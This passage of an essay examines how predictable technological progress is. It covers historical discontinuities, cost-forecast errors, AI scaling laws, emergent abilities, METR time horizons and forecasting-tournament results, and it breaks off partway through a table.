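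Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, they give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. When Szilard wrote in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They also mention a 1903 *New York Times* article that put a working flying machine one to ten million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. *Timing Technology*, an essay on start-ups, reports the same pattern in business, where forecasters are often right about what is possible and desirable but years off about when it will arrive.

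Szilard's letter came at an early stage, however. In 1941, the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to study the bomb, estimated that material for a first weapon could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, about a year and a half later, which is a small error for a weapon with no precedent. By 1941, physicists knew much more about the process and could describe the kind of plant they would need, so estimating the date had become partly an engineering problem. The *New York Times* article is only one example of a very bad forecast.

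### Discoveries that several people made

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the necessary elements and enough able people to combine them. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton examined 264 such cases and concluded that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. He thought that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if those researchers had not stopped when they saw the result in print.

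This is a partial reply to Popper. If several people make the same discovery at about the same time, it probably depended on conditions they shared, such as a new instrument or an earlier result. Someone who observed those conditions could have predicted that the discovery would come soon without making it. One example from AI is backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the connections in a neural network during training. Paul Werbos, David Parker, Yann LeCun and a group around David Rumelhart developed it separately between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

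But the right conditions do not guarantee a discovery. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people who each reach blindly for one of 1,000 ripe apples. By chance alone, about 26% of the apples will be reached for by two or more people, and about 37% will be left on the tree. Multiple discoveries can therefore be common even if many possible discoveries never happen. Shared conditions still matter in this model, because the apples have to be ripe.

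Discoveries made at "the same time" can also be years apart. According to the psychologist Dean Simonton, the discoveries came within a year of each other in only about a fifth of Merton's cases, and were spread over ten years or more in about a third. A forecaster who correctly saw that a discovery was near could still be wrong about the date by a decade. It is also much easier to identify the necessary conditions afterwards. Ogburn and Thomas knew which elements had made up the telephone because the telephone already existed, and they did not list combinations that looked equally promising but led nowhere. Multiple discovery is a reason to think that some breakthroughs are foreseeable, but it does not show how often anyone could have foreseen them.

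### Measuring a jump in years

Famous examples can support either side, so a count of many technologies is more useful. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology had jumped ahead of its past trend, to get a baseline for judging whether AI might do the same.

The researchers expressed each jump, or discontinuity, as the number of years by which the progress came early:

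jump = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

In their worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, they measured progress using the growth rate instead.

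The result depends heavily on the past rate. If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, the same increase from 600 to 800 would be a jump of only five years. Time spent waiting for progress also reduces the size of a jump, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once does not count as a discontinuity (AI Impacts, 2019). The result also depends on the curve the researchers chose for the past trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the earlier growth in ship size quite well.

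The group called a jump "substantial" if it was at least ten years and "large" if it was at least a hundred. A researcher then called the jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to be a definite departure from it. This check mattered because a very noisy or sparse trend can produce large jumps by accident.

### How often technologies jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

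| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

One event can cause jumps in several trends, and only ten events were behind the 14 large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them:

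- the Pyramid of Djoser, in structure height;
- the *Great Eastern*, in ship size;
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in message speed;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in travel speed;
- the George Washington Bridge, in bridge span;
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, in altitude;
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power for a given weight;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon;
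- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, in the highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance.

Each trend averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed about 14% of total progress, so most progress still came from smaller steps. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

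Nuclear weapons made one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, doubling once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. That increase took roughly eleven more doublings, equal to over 5,500 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts' fuller calculation gives about 7,000 years.

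Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, a photo-labelling contest. Many researchers date the current AI boom from the neural network AlexNet's win there in 2012, but AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend.

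This is weaker evidence about AlexNet than it seems. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012. On a straight-line trend of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet was about three years ahead. Even a system with no errors would have been less than ten years ahead, because 25.8 points is under eleven years of progress and one year had passed. AI Impacts also tried a logarithmic scale, on which a ten-year jump was possible but would have required an error rate below 10%. Two years of data are also very little to extrapolate from.

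The number of jumps also varied with the kind of measure. The 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are trying hard to improve something, but it is weak evidence because the second group had only six trends.

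### Why the rates are an upper bound

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. This share is not an estimate of the chance of such a jump in a randomly chosen technology, because the researchers deliberately chose technologies and measures that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. About fifty of the suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

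If trends with jumps were ten times as likely to enter the study as trends without them, a sample in which 32% of trends had jumps could come from a population in which only 4.5% did. Nobody knows the real selection effect, so AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound. The bound is approximate because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

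The bound also covers only measures with a past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that the group leaves out increases from zero, because otherwise the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in first-ever events. The group replies that an important new technology should also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. That is plausible for a new source of wealth but less convincing for a new kind of accident, which could kill hundreds of people without visibly changing total accidental deaths.

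The same analysis reviews several reasons to expect a jump around AGI and finds none of them convincing, although it calls the question open. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. Another is that developers could quickly run many copies of the first AGI. AI Impacts replies that a new audio player can spread just as easily but replaces one that was only slightly worse, so copying can amplify a jump without causing one.

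These answers seem reasonable, but the one about simple algorithms depends on jumps being rare. The group had verified only about five jumps when it wrote the analysis, and it later found many more. The low base rate is still some evidence against a jump in any particular measure, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away, because smooth progress can also be fast.

### How errors grow when a trend continues

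If large jumps are uncommon, extrapolation should often work, and the statistical record suggests that it does. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. It used each formula to forecast costs from only the data up to a past date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

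Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, then worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost falls by a constant amount each year, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

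K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out, so it grows only in proportion to time. The second comes from the error in the estimated rate, which has variance K²/m. That error repeats every year of the forecast, so the second term grows with the square of time. With five years of data, the second term is larger for any forecast longer than five years.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical product that costs $100 today. Its cost has been falling by about 10% a year, K is 0.1, and the forecast uses five past changes. The range should contain the true cost about two-thirds of the time.

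| Years ahead | Central forecast | Two-thirds range | Chance that cost is below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $81–$101 | 82% |
| 5 | $61 | $44–$83 | 94% |
| 10 | $37 | $21–$64 | 97% |
| 20 | $14 | $5–$37 | 98% |

The top of the range is about 1.2 times the bottom after one year and more than seven times the bottom after twenty. But the forecaster becomes more confident that the product will be cheaper, because the expected fall grows faster than the error at first. The direction of routine progress can therefore be easier to predict over twenty years than over one, even though its size is much harder to predict.

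Real errors are larger than in this example, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, the errors from 53 technologies at different horizons followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate beforehand how far off a cost forecast is likely to be, a considerable advantage over forecasting events with no comparable record.

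However, long cost records exist mainly for technologies that survived, so the results may be too favourable for new ones. The basic model also has thin tails. With K at 0.1, the nuclear jump from 2 to 4,500 would be about 70 standard deviations from a one-year forecast, which makes it practically impossible under the model. This mismatch may arise partly because the model forecasts cost, while the nuclear jump was in explosive power. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosives cheaper for a given amount of power, so an extrapolation of cost might have remained accurate after 1945 even though an extrapolation of power did not.

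### Could anyone have seen the jumps coming?

A large jump in a measure shows that extrapolating from its past values would have given a very bad forecast, but someone with other information might still have predicted the jump. Grace's example is the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft in the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone following both trends could have predicted that delivery speed would jump as soon as a rocket had the range.

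The first non-stop transatlantic flight followed a similar pattern. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909, but it could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By the time aircraft had the range, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

Two smooth trends can produce such a jump. Suppose ships start at a speed of 100 and improve by 2% a year, while planes start at 10 and improve by 30% a year but cannot cross the ocean until year 15. The planes overtake the ships in the tenth year and are 3.8 times as fast when they first cross. The speed record for crossing the ocean then jumps by as much as ships would improve in about 67 years. Anyone who also measured planes over land would have had years of warning that the ocean record alone did not give.

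Other jumps came from projects that people already knew about. The second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866, was a jump of 1,335 years even when measured from the first, because it carried messages much faster. But the first cable had worked for about a month in 1858, and Cyrus Field spent years raising money for another. That a second cable could work was hardly surprising, though the first cable's success alone did not show how fast the second would be. The date was also hard to predict because the cable broke during the 1865 attempt and the crew lost the end at sea. The size of the steamship *Great Eastern* was even easier to foresee, because anyone who saw the plans knew how large it would be.

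Theory predicted the power of nuclear weapons much better than the trend in explosives did. Once physicists had discovered fission, they could calculate the energy it releases from the masses of the atoms involved, so they knew that a bomb would be vastly more powerful than any chemical explosive. They could predict the approximate size of the jump before they could say when, or even whether, a bomb would work. But nobody could make this calculation before fission was discovered, so the warning came only a few years before the bomb, and secrecy then kept it from most of the public.

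An event can also be a breakthrough without causing a jump. Penicillin caused no jump of ten years or more in US deaths from syphilis, partly because treatment was already improving quickly. In Western Europe, the printing press had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production than on its level, and the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Someone who extended the old trend for ten years would have underestimated production by only about 9%, but after a century the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.6. So a smooth graph does not show that people foresaw the ideas behind it. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow.

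In superconductors, the more surprising discovery caused the smaller jump. For decades, physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and few expected to find it in ceramics. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. The 140-year jump came in 1987, when a related material passed 90 kelvin. By then, laboratories were searching similar ceramics. A forecaster who knew about the 1986 result had good reason to expect new records, though probably not one three times as high.

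## How predictable capabilities are as models grow

AI developers can build a series of models that differ only in size and check whether results from the small ones predict results from the large ones. They have a strong reason to do this because the largest models are far too expensive to develop by trial and error. The formulas they use to extrapolate from small models to large ones are called scaling laws.

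### From small models to a large one

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln p. The average of these errors is the loss. The usual scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

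where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as it gets more data. E is the error that would remain however large both became, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. Researchers train many small models, record the size, data and loss of each, and find the five constants that fit best. They then enter the N and D of a model that does not exist yet.

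In Hoffmann's fit, E was about 1.69, A 406, B 411, α 0.34 and β 0.28. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. With 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the loss should be 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 1.91. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from about 8% (e^(−2.58)) in the smaller model to about 15% in the larger one. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the larger run needs 10,000 times as much.

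Even a relationship as regular as a scaling law must be measured carefully. The two most influential studies of scaling laws contradicted each other, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In the first, from 2020, researchers concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Hoffmann's team later concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little data.

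Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to hyperparameters, the training settings that researchers choose, such as how fast the model learns. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are the most sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who finds no trend among small models may therefore have tuned them badly. But the test model was only about eight times larger than the largest one in the fit, and the researchers warn that small errors compound when the loss is extrapolated much further.

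### What the average leaves out

The loss is an average over every token, and few tokens depend on any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% probability to giving it 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, so its overall loss falls by less than 0.0005, compared with the drop of 0.67 from growth in the Hoffmann example. A forecaster could therefore predict the larger model's loss to within 0.001 and still not know whether it can add.

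According to research that Lourie and colleagues rely on, models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. But nobody knows what those abilities are until someone has trained a model to that loss.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew attention to this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which gave the phenomenon its name.

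Rylan Schaeffer and his co-authors replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring methods create many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
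|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When an answer counts only if every token is right, accuracy per token can rise steadily while the score stays near zero at first, then rises sharply. For a ten-token answer, raising accuracy per token from 80% to 95% lifts the score from about 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the improvement became gradual.

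This explains how a steady improvement can look like a jump. The jump still matters, because a bank can't use a transfer with only nine of its ten digits correct. The explanation also helps a forecaster only if they can predict p, the accuracy per token, very precisely. A prediction of 90%, give or take two points, implies a score between 28% and 43% on a ten-token answer.

The explanation also does not cover every case. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites studies that found sharp jumps even with continuous measures. The review suggests that loss is a better guide than the number of parameters, because on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, and then improve. That level is useful once known, but researchers find it by watching a model cross it.

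Abrupt changes can still follow a regular pattern. Kendiukhov describes an analysis of how well 34 models used earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Every model with more than one layer improved suddenly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, as a particular kind of internal circuit formed. Anyone who had seen this in a few models could have predicted it fairly well in the next.

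Chance also affects when a capability appears. Training starts from random numbers, which are set by a value called a seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments in which models of the same size learned addition from different seeds and were then tested on longer problems than those in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. As size increased, the ability seemed to improve smoothly with some seeds and emerge suddenly with others, depending on when a run moved from the poor cluster to the good one. A forecaster could estimate what share of runs will succeed at a given size, but a company that trains its largest model only once needs to know whether that particular run will succeed.

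The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that emergence is a real property of neural networks, as it is of other complex systems, and not an effect of measurement. He cites a finding that changing one of a network's starting numbers by about one part in ten billion can affect the network as much as replacing all of them. This sensitivity may well explain why two runs turn out differently, but it can't by itself make abilities unpredictable, because the same networks' loss follows a formula.

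### How often task scores follow a law

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how common irregular results are. It plots performance against the loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, had no trend, or improved suddenly.

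Emergence is only one of several ways a task could fail, so the 61% failure rate does not measure how common emergence is. The standard was also fairly strict. A task passed if a simple transformation made its results linear, so a steep S-shaped curve counted as irregular, although other researchers fit such curves successfully.

Whether performance on a task changes predictably as models grow may depend on the study. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and found that three showed different trends in the two teams' results. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one team's models but followed a predictable trend in the other's. The teams had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. On another test, one team saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

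Researchers at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and related accuracy directly to computing:

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy and C the amount of computing used in training. If every tenfold increase in computing halves the left-hand side, for example, accuracy goes from 20% to 45%, 67% and 82%. Their 130 training runs produced models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger on twelve benchmarks. The average error was 2 percentage points. The largest, on the school mathematics problems of a benchmark called GSM8K, was 5.6 points.

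These findings conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe constant, including the ratio of data to parameters, which removes much of the variation between experiments. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. This is sensible for planning the next training run, but it excludes the small models that show no sign of an ability, which are the models at issue in the dispute about emergence.

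OpenAI had an early success in forecasting GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. It noted that individual problems could get harder for larger models even while the average improved smoothly. So a benchmark score can hide irregular results, as the loss does.

The best score that developers can reach with a given amount of computing also depends on the many ways they modify models after the initial training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered results on six benchmarks from about 7,000 versions of language models. For each amount of computing, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. They checked whether the estimate from one period, usually three months long, still held in the next. On four benchmarks, the share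 of new models below the estimated score stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, more new models exceeded it than predicted, because developers kept finding ways to get better results from the same computing.

That is weaker evidence of predictability than it sounds, because a line drawn far too high would have 100% of models below it, which is also within two points of 98%. The S-shaped curve does better on a stricter measure, which penalises a line for being too high as well as too low, but its penalty was only about 21% lower than that of a flat line, which doesn't vary with computing. Zhang and colleagues also compared the periods only at amounts of computing that appeared in both, so they tested whether the relationship lasts from one quarter to the next, not whether it extends to larger models.

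### Starting from a score of zero

Extrapolation works best for tasks that AI systems can already do to some extent. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that it works badly for tasks they cannot do at all, since there is no trend to extend. For example, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the near-zero scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on problems from an American mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would get almost everything right, but the model scored 12%, so the forecast was 88 percentage points too high.

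They address this by making the test easier, giving the model part of a worked solution. They show either the opening or the full text with some words hidden, and vary how much they reveal. Small models that score zero on the original problems then get some right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as they see more of the solution. In the Delphi family of models, unaided scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, even models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

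The forecast comes from a single curve fitted to all the results at once. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, accuracy depends on the sum

β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is now the logarithm (to base 10) of the computing and H the amount of help. Help of size H therefore raises the score as much as β₂H/β₁ additional powers of ten of computing. Once researchers know this exchange rate, they can set H to zero and read off what a larger model would score unaided.

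Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. For the Qwen2.5 forecast, it fell from 88 points to 3. A variant in which a stronger model influences each word of the answer predicted the score of a Delphi model trained with 10²³ operations, using only Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰. Its prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it could use models a hundred times larger.

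These are strong results for the cases that most resemble emergence, and they count against the idea that a score of zero contains no information about future performance. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose combinations of models and benchmarks in which some models scored zero and others did not, so the 21-point error is not typical of scaling laws. They also already had the large models' scores when they tested the method. Accuracy depended on averaging over several training runs at most sizes. With a single run at each size, the average error of the variant with the stronger model rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

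The larger limitation is that people must supply the problems and their solutions. The method can estimate when a model will solve a known kind of problem, which would help safety teams watch for dangerous abilities they have already thought of. It cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI systems could then do. The table does not include image generation, programming, mathematics or reading comprehension, which were all prominent by 2025, and extrapolating from the abilities it lists would not have added them.

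### From size to dates

A scaling law relates performance to computing power, so predicting when a capability will arrive also requires predicting how much computing power developers will use and how efficiently. Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of this reduction that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

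Suppose an ability needs ten times the computing used in today's largest training run. With runs held at that size, better software alone would bring the ability within reach in a little over three years if its efficiency doubled each year, in one year if it rose tenfold each year, and in about seven months if it rose fiftyfold each year. Even if the law gave the required model size exactly, the date would still be uncertain by years.

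Some improvements also matter more at larger scales, so small experiments understate them. Epoch AI's post describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design. At 10¹⁵ operations, the older design needed 6.3 times as much computing to match the transformer. At thirty times that scale, it needed 26 times as much. A researcher who measured the advantage at the smaller scale and assumed it was constant would have underestimated it at the larger scale by a factor of about four.

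In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that between 2026 and 2030 progress will slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They also describe current abilities as "jagged", because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. People therefore still disagree about specific abilities as well as the overall pace.

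### An index and a single test

Released models show the same contrast between averages and particulars. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch has estimated recent growth at 14 to 15 points a year, and the last two scores imply about 16.

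This progress was steady, but forecasting it still required choosing which growth rate to extend. A forecaster in August 2025 who used the average rate since GPT-4, about 10 points a year, would have predicted 161 for September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that growth had accelerated in April 2024 to about 15 points a year. Using that rate, the forecaster would have predicted 166. Although the index rose smoothly throughout, the forecast would have been off by six points if the forecaster had missed the acceleration and by one point if they had noticed it.

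Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose much faster. It consists of interactive environments whose rules the system must work out for itself, and humans can solve all of them. The best score from a leading model was 0.5% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September on the test setup that the foundation treats as comparable. The Epoch index would have gained about seven points in those months at its usual pace. Nobody could have inferred the change on ARC-AGI-3 from the index alone.

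The ARC-AGI-3 scores showed no trend to extend in March and only a slight one by July. A straight line through the March and July scores gives about 40% for early September, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points gives roughly 65%, close to the actual result. This is weak evidence because it rests on two points and a curve chosen with hindsight, but it fits the experiments on families of models, in which forecasts improved once scores rose above zero.

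The score also depended heavily on the test setup. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The way testers prompt or equip a model is the p in Costa's formula. Here it raised the score by 37 points, more than the model's lead over Claude Opus 5. A forecaster who predicted the model's ability correctly but the setup wrongly would have missed the score by that much.

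### Two ways to extend one trend

Even without a jump, a forecast depends on where the trend begins, as it did for economic growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks that systems can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

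In the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days) between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 3.4-fold a year (2^(365/207)). In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year, and 131 days for the period since 2023. The table extrapolates at all three rates from the 320-minute horizon that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

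| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 18 hours | 60 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the forecast is for tasks that take about a week and a half of full-time work at the slowest rate and about nine months at the fastest. These forecasts differ by a factor of 25, even though every row assumes smooth exponential growth with no breakthrough.

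The three rates can already be partly tested. Over the nine months between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, they predict horizons of 14, 24 and 48 hours. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the fastest rate came closest. Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. However, Faisal's account is second-hand, relying on a report in The Information, and METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

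The measurements are also very imprecise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about eleven months of progress at the fastest rate in the table or about two years at the slowest. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. In its January revision, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

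The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train systems by trial and error on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Such training is much harder when success is a matter of opinion or takes years to confirm. A trend in checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

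*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, makes a similar criticism using data from inside AI companies. Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's trend, including those that infer time horizons from the Epoch index, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed in the company's own work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparable data. But if he is right, a forecaster could have extended METR's curve accurately and still been wrong about how much research AI systems would do.

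## Forecasting tournaments: the scored record

Naam's criticism applies to people who extend a curve and trust the result. Forecasters in a tournament can adjust or ignore the curve based on what else they know, and the organisers later compare their answers with what happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, describes individual breakthroughs as unpredictable but longer-term progress in many fields as "impressively regular". It also notes that the researchers expected many of the survey's milestones within a decade, so the reliability of their forecasts could be checked by then. Tournaments and expert panels now provide some evidence of how reliable forecasters are.

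### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It was one of the studies of extreme risks that Tetlock and others started around the time of his dispute with Taleb. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century, and tried to persuade each other.

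By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four outcomes that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth, reached in July 2025, was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

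| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
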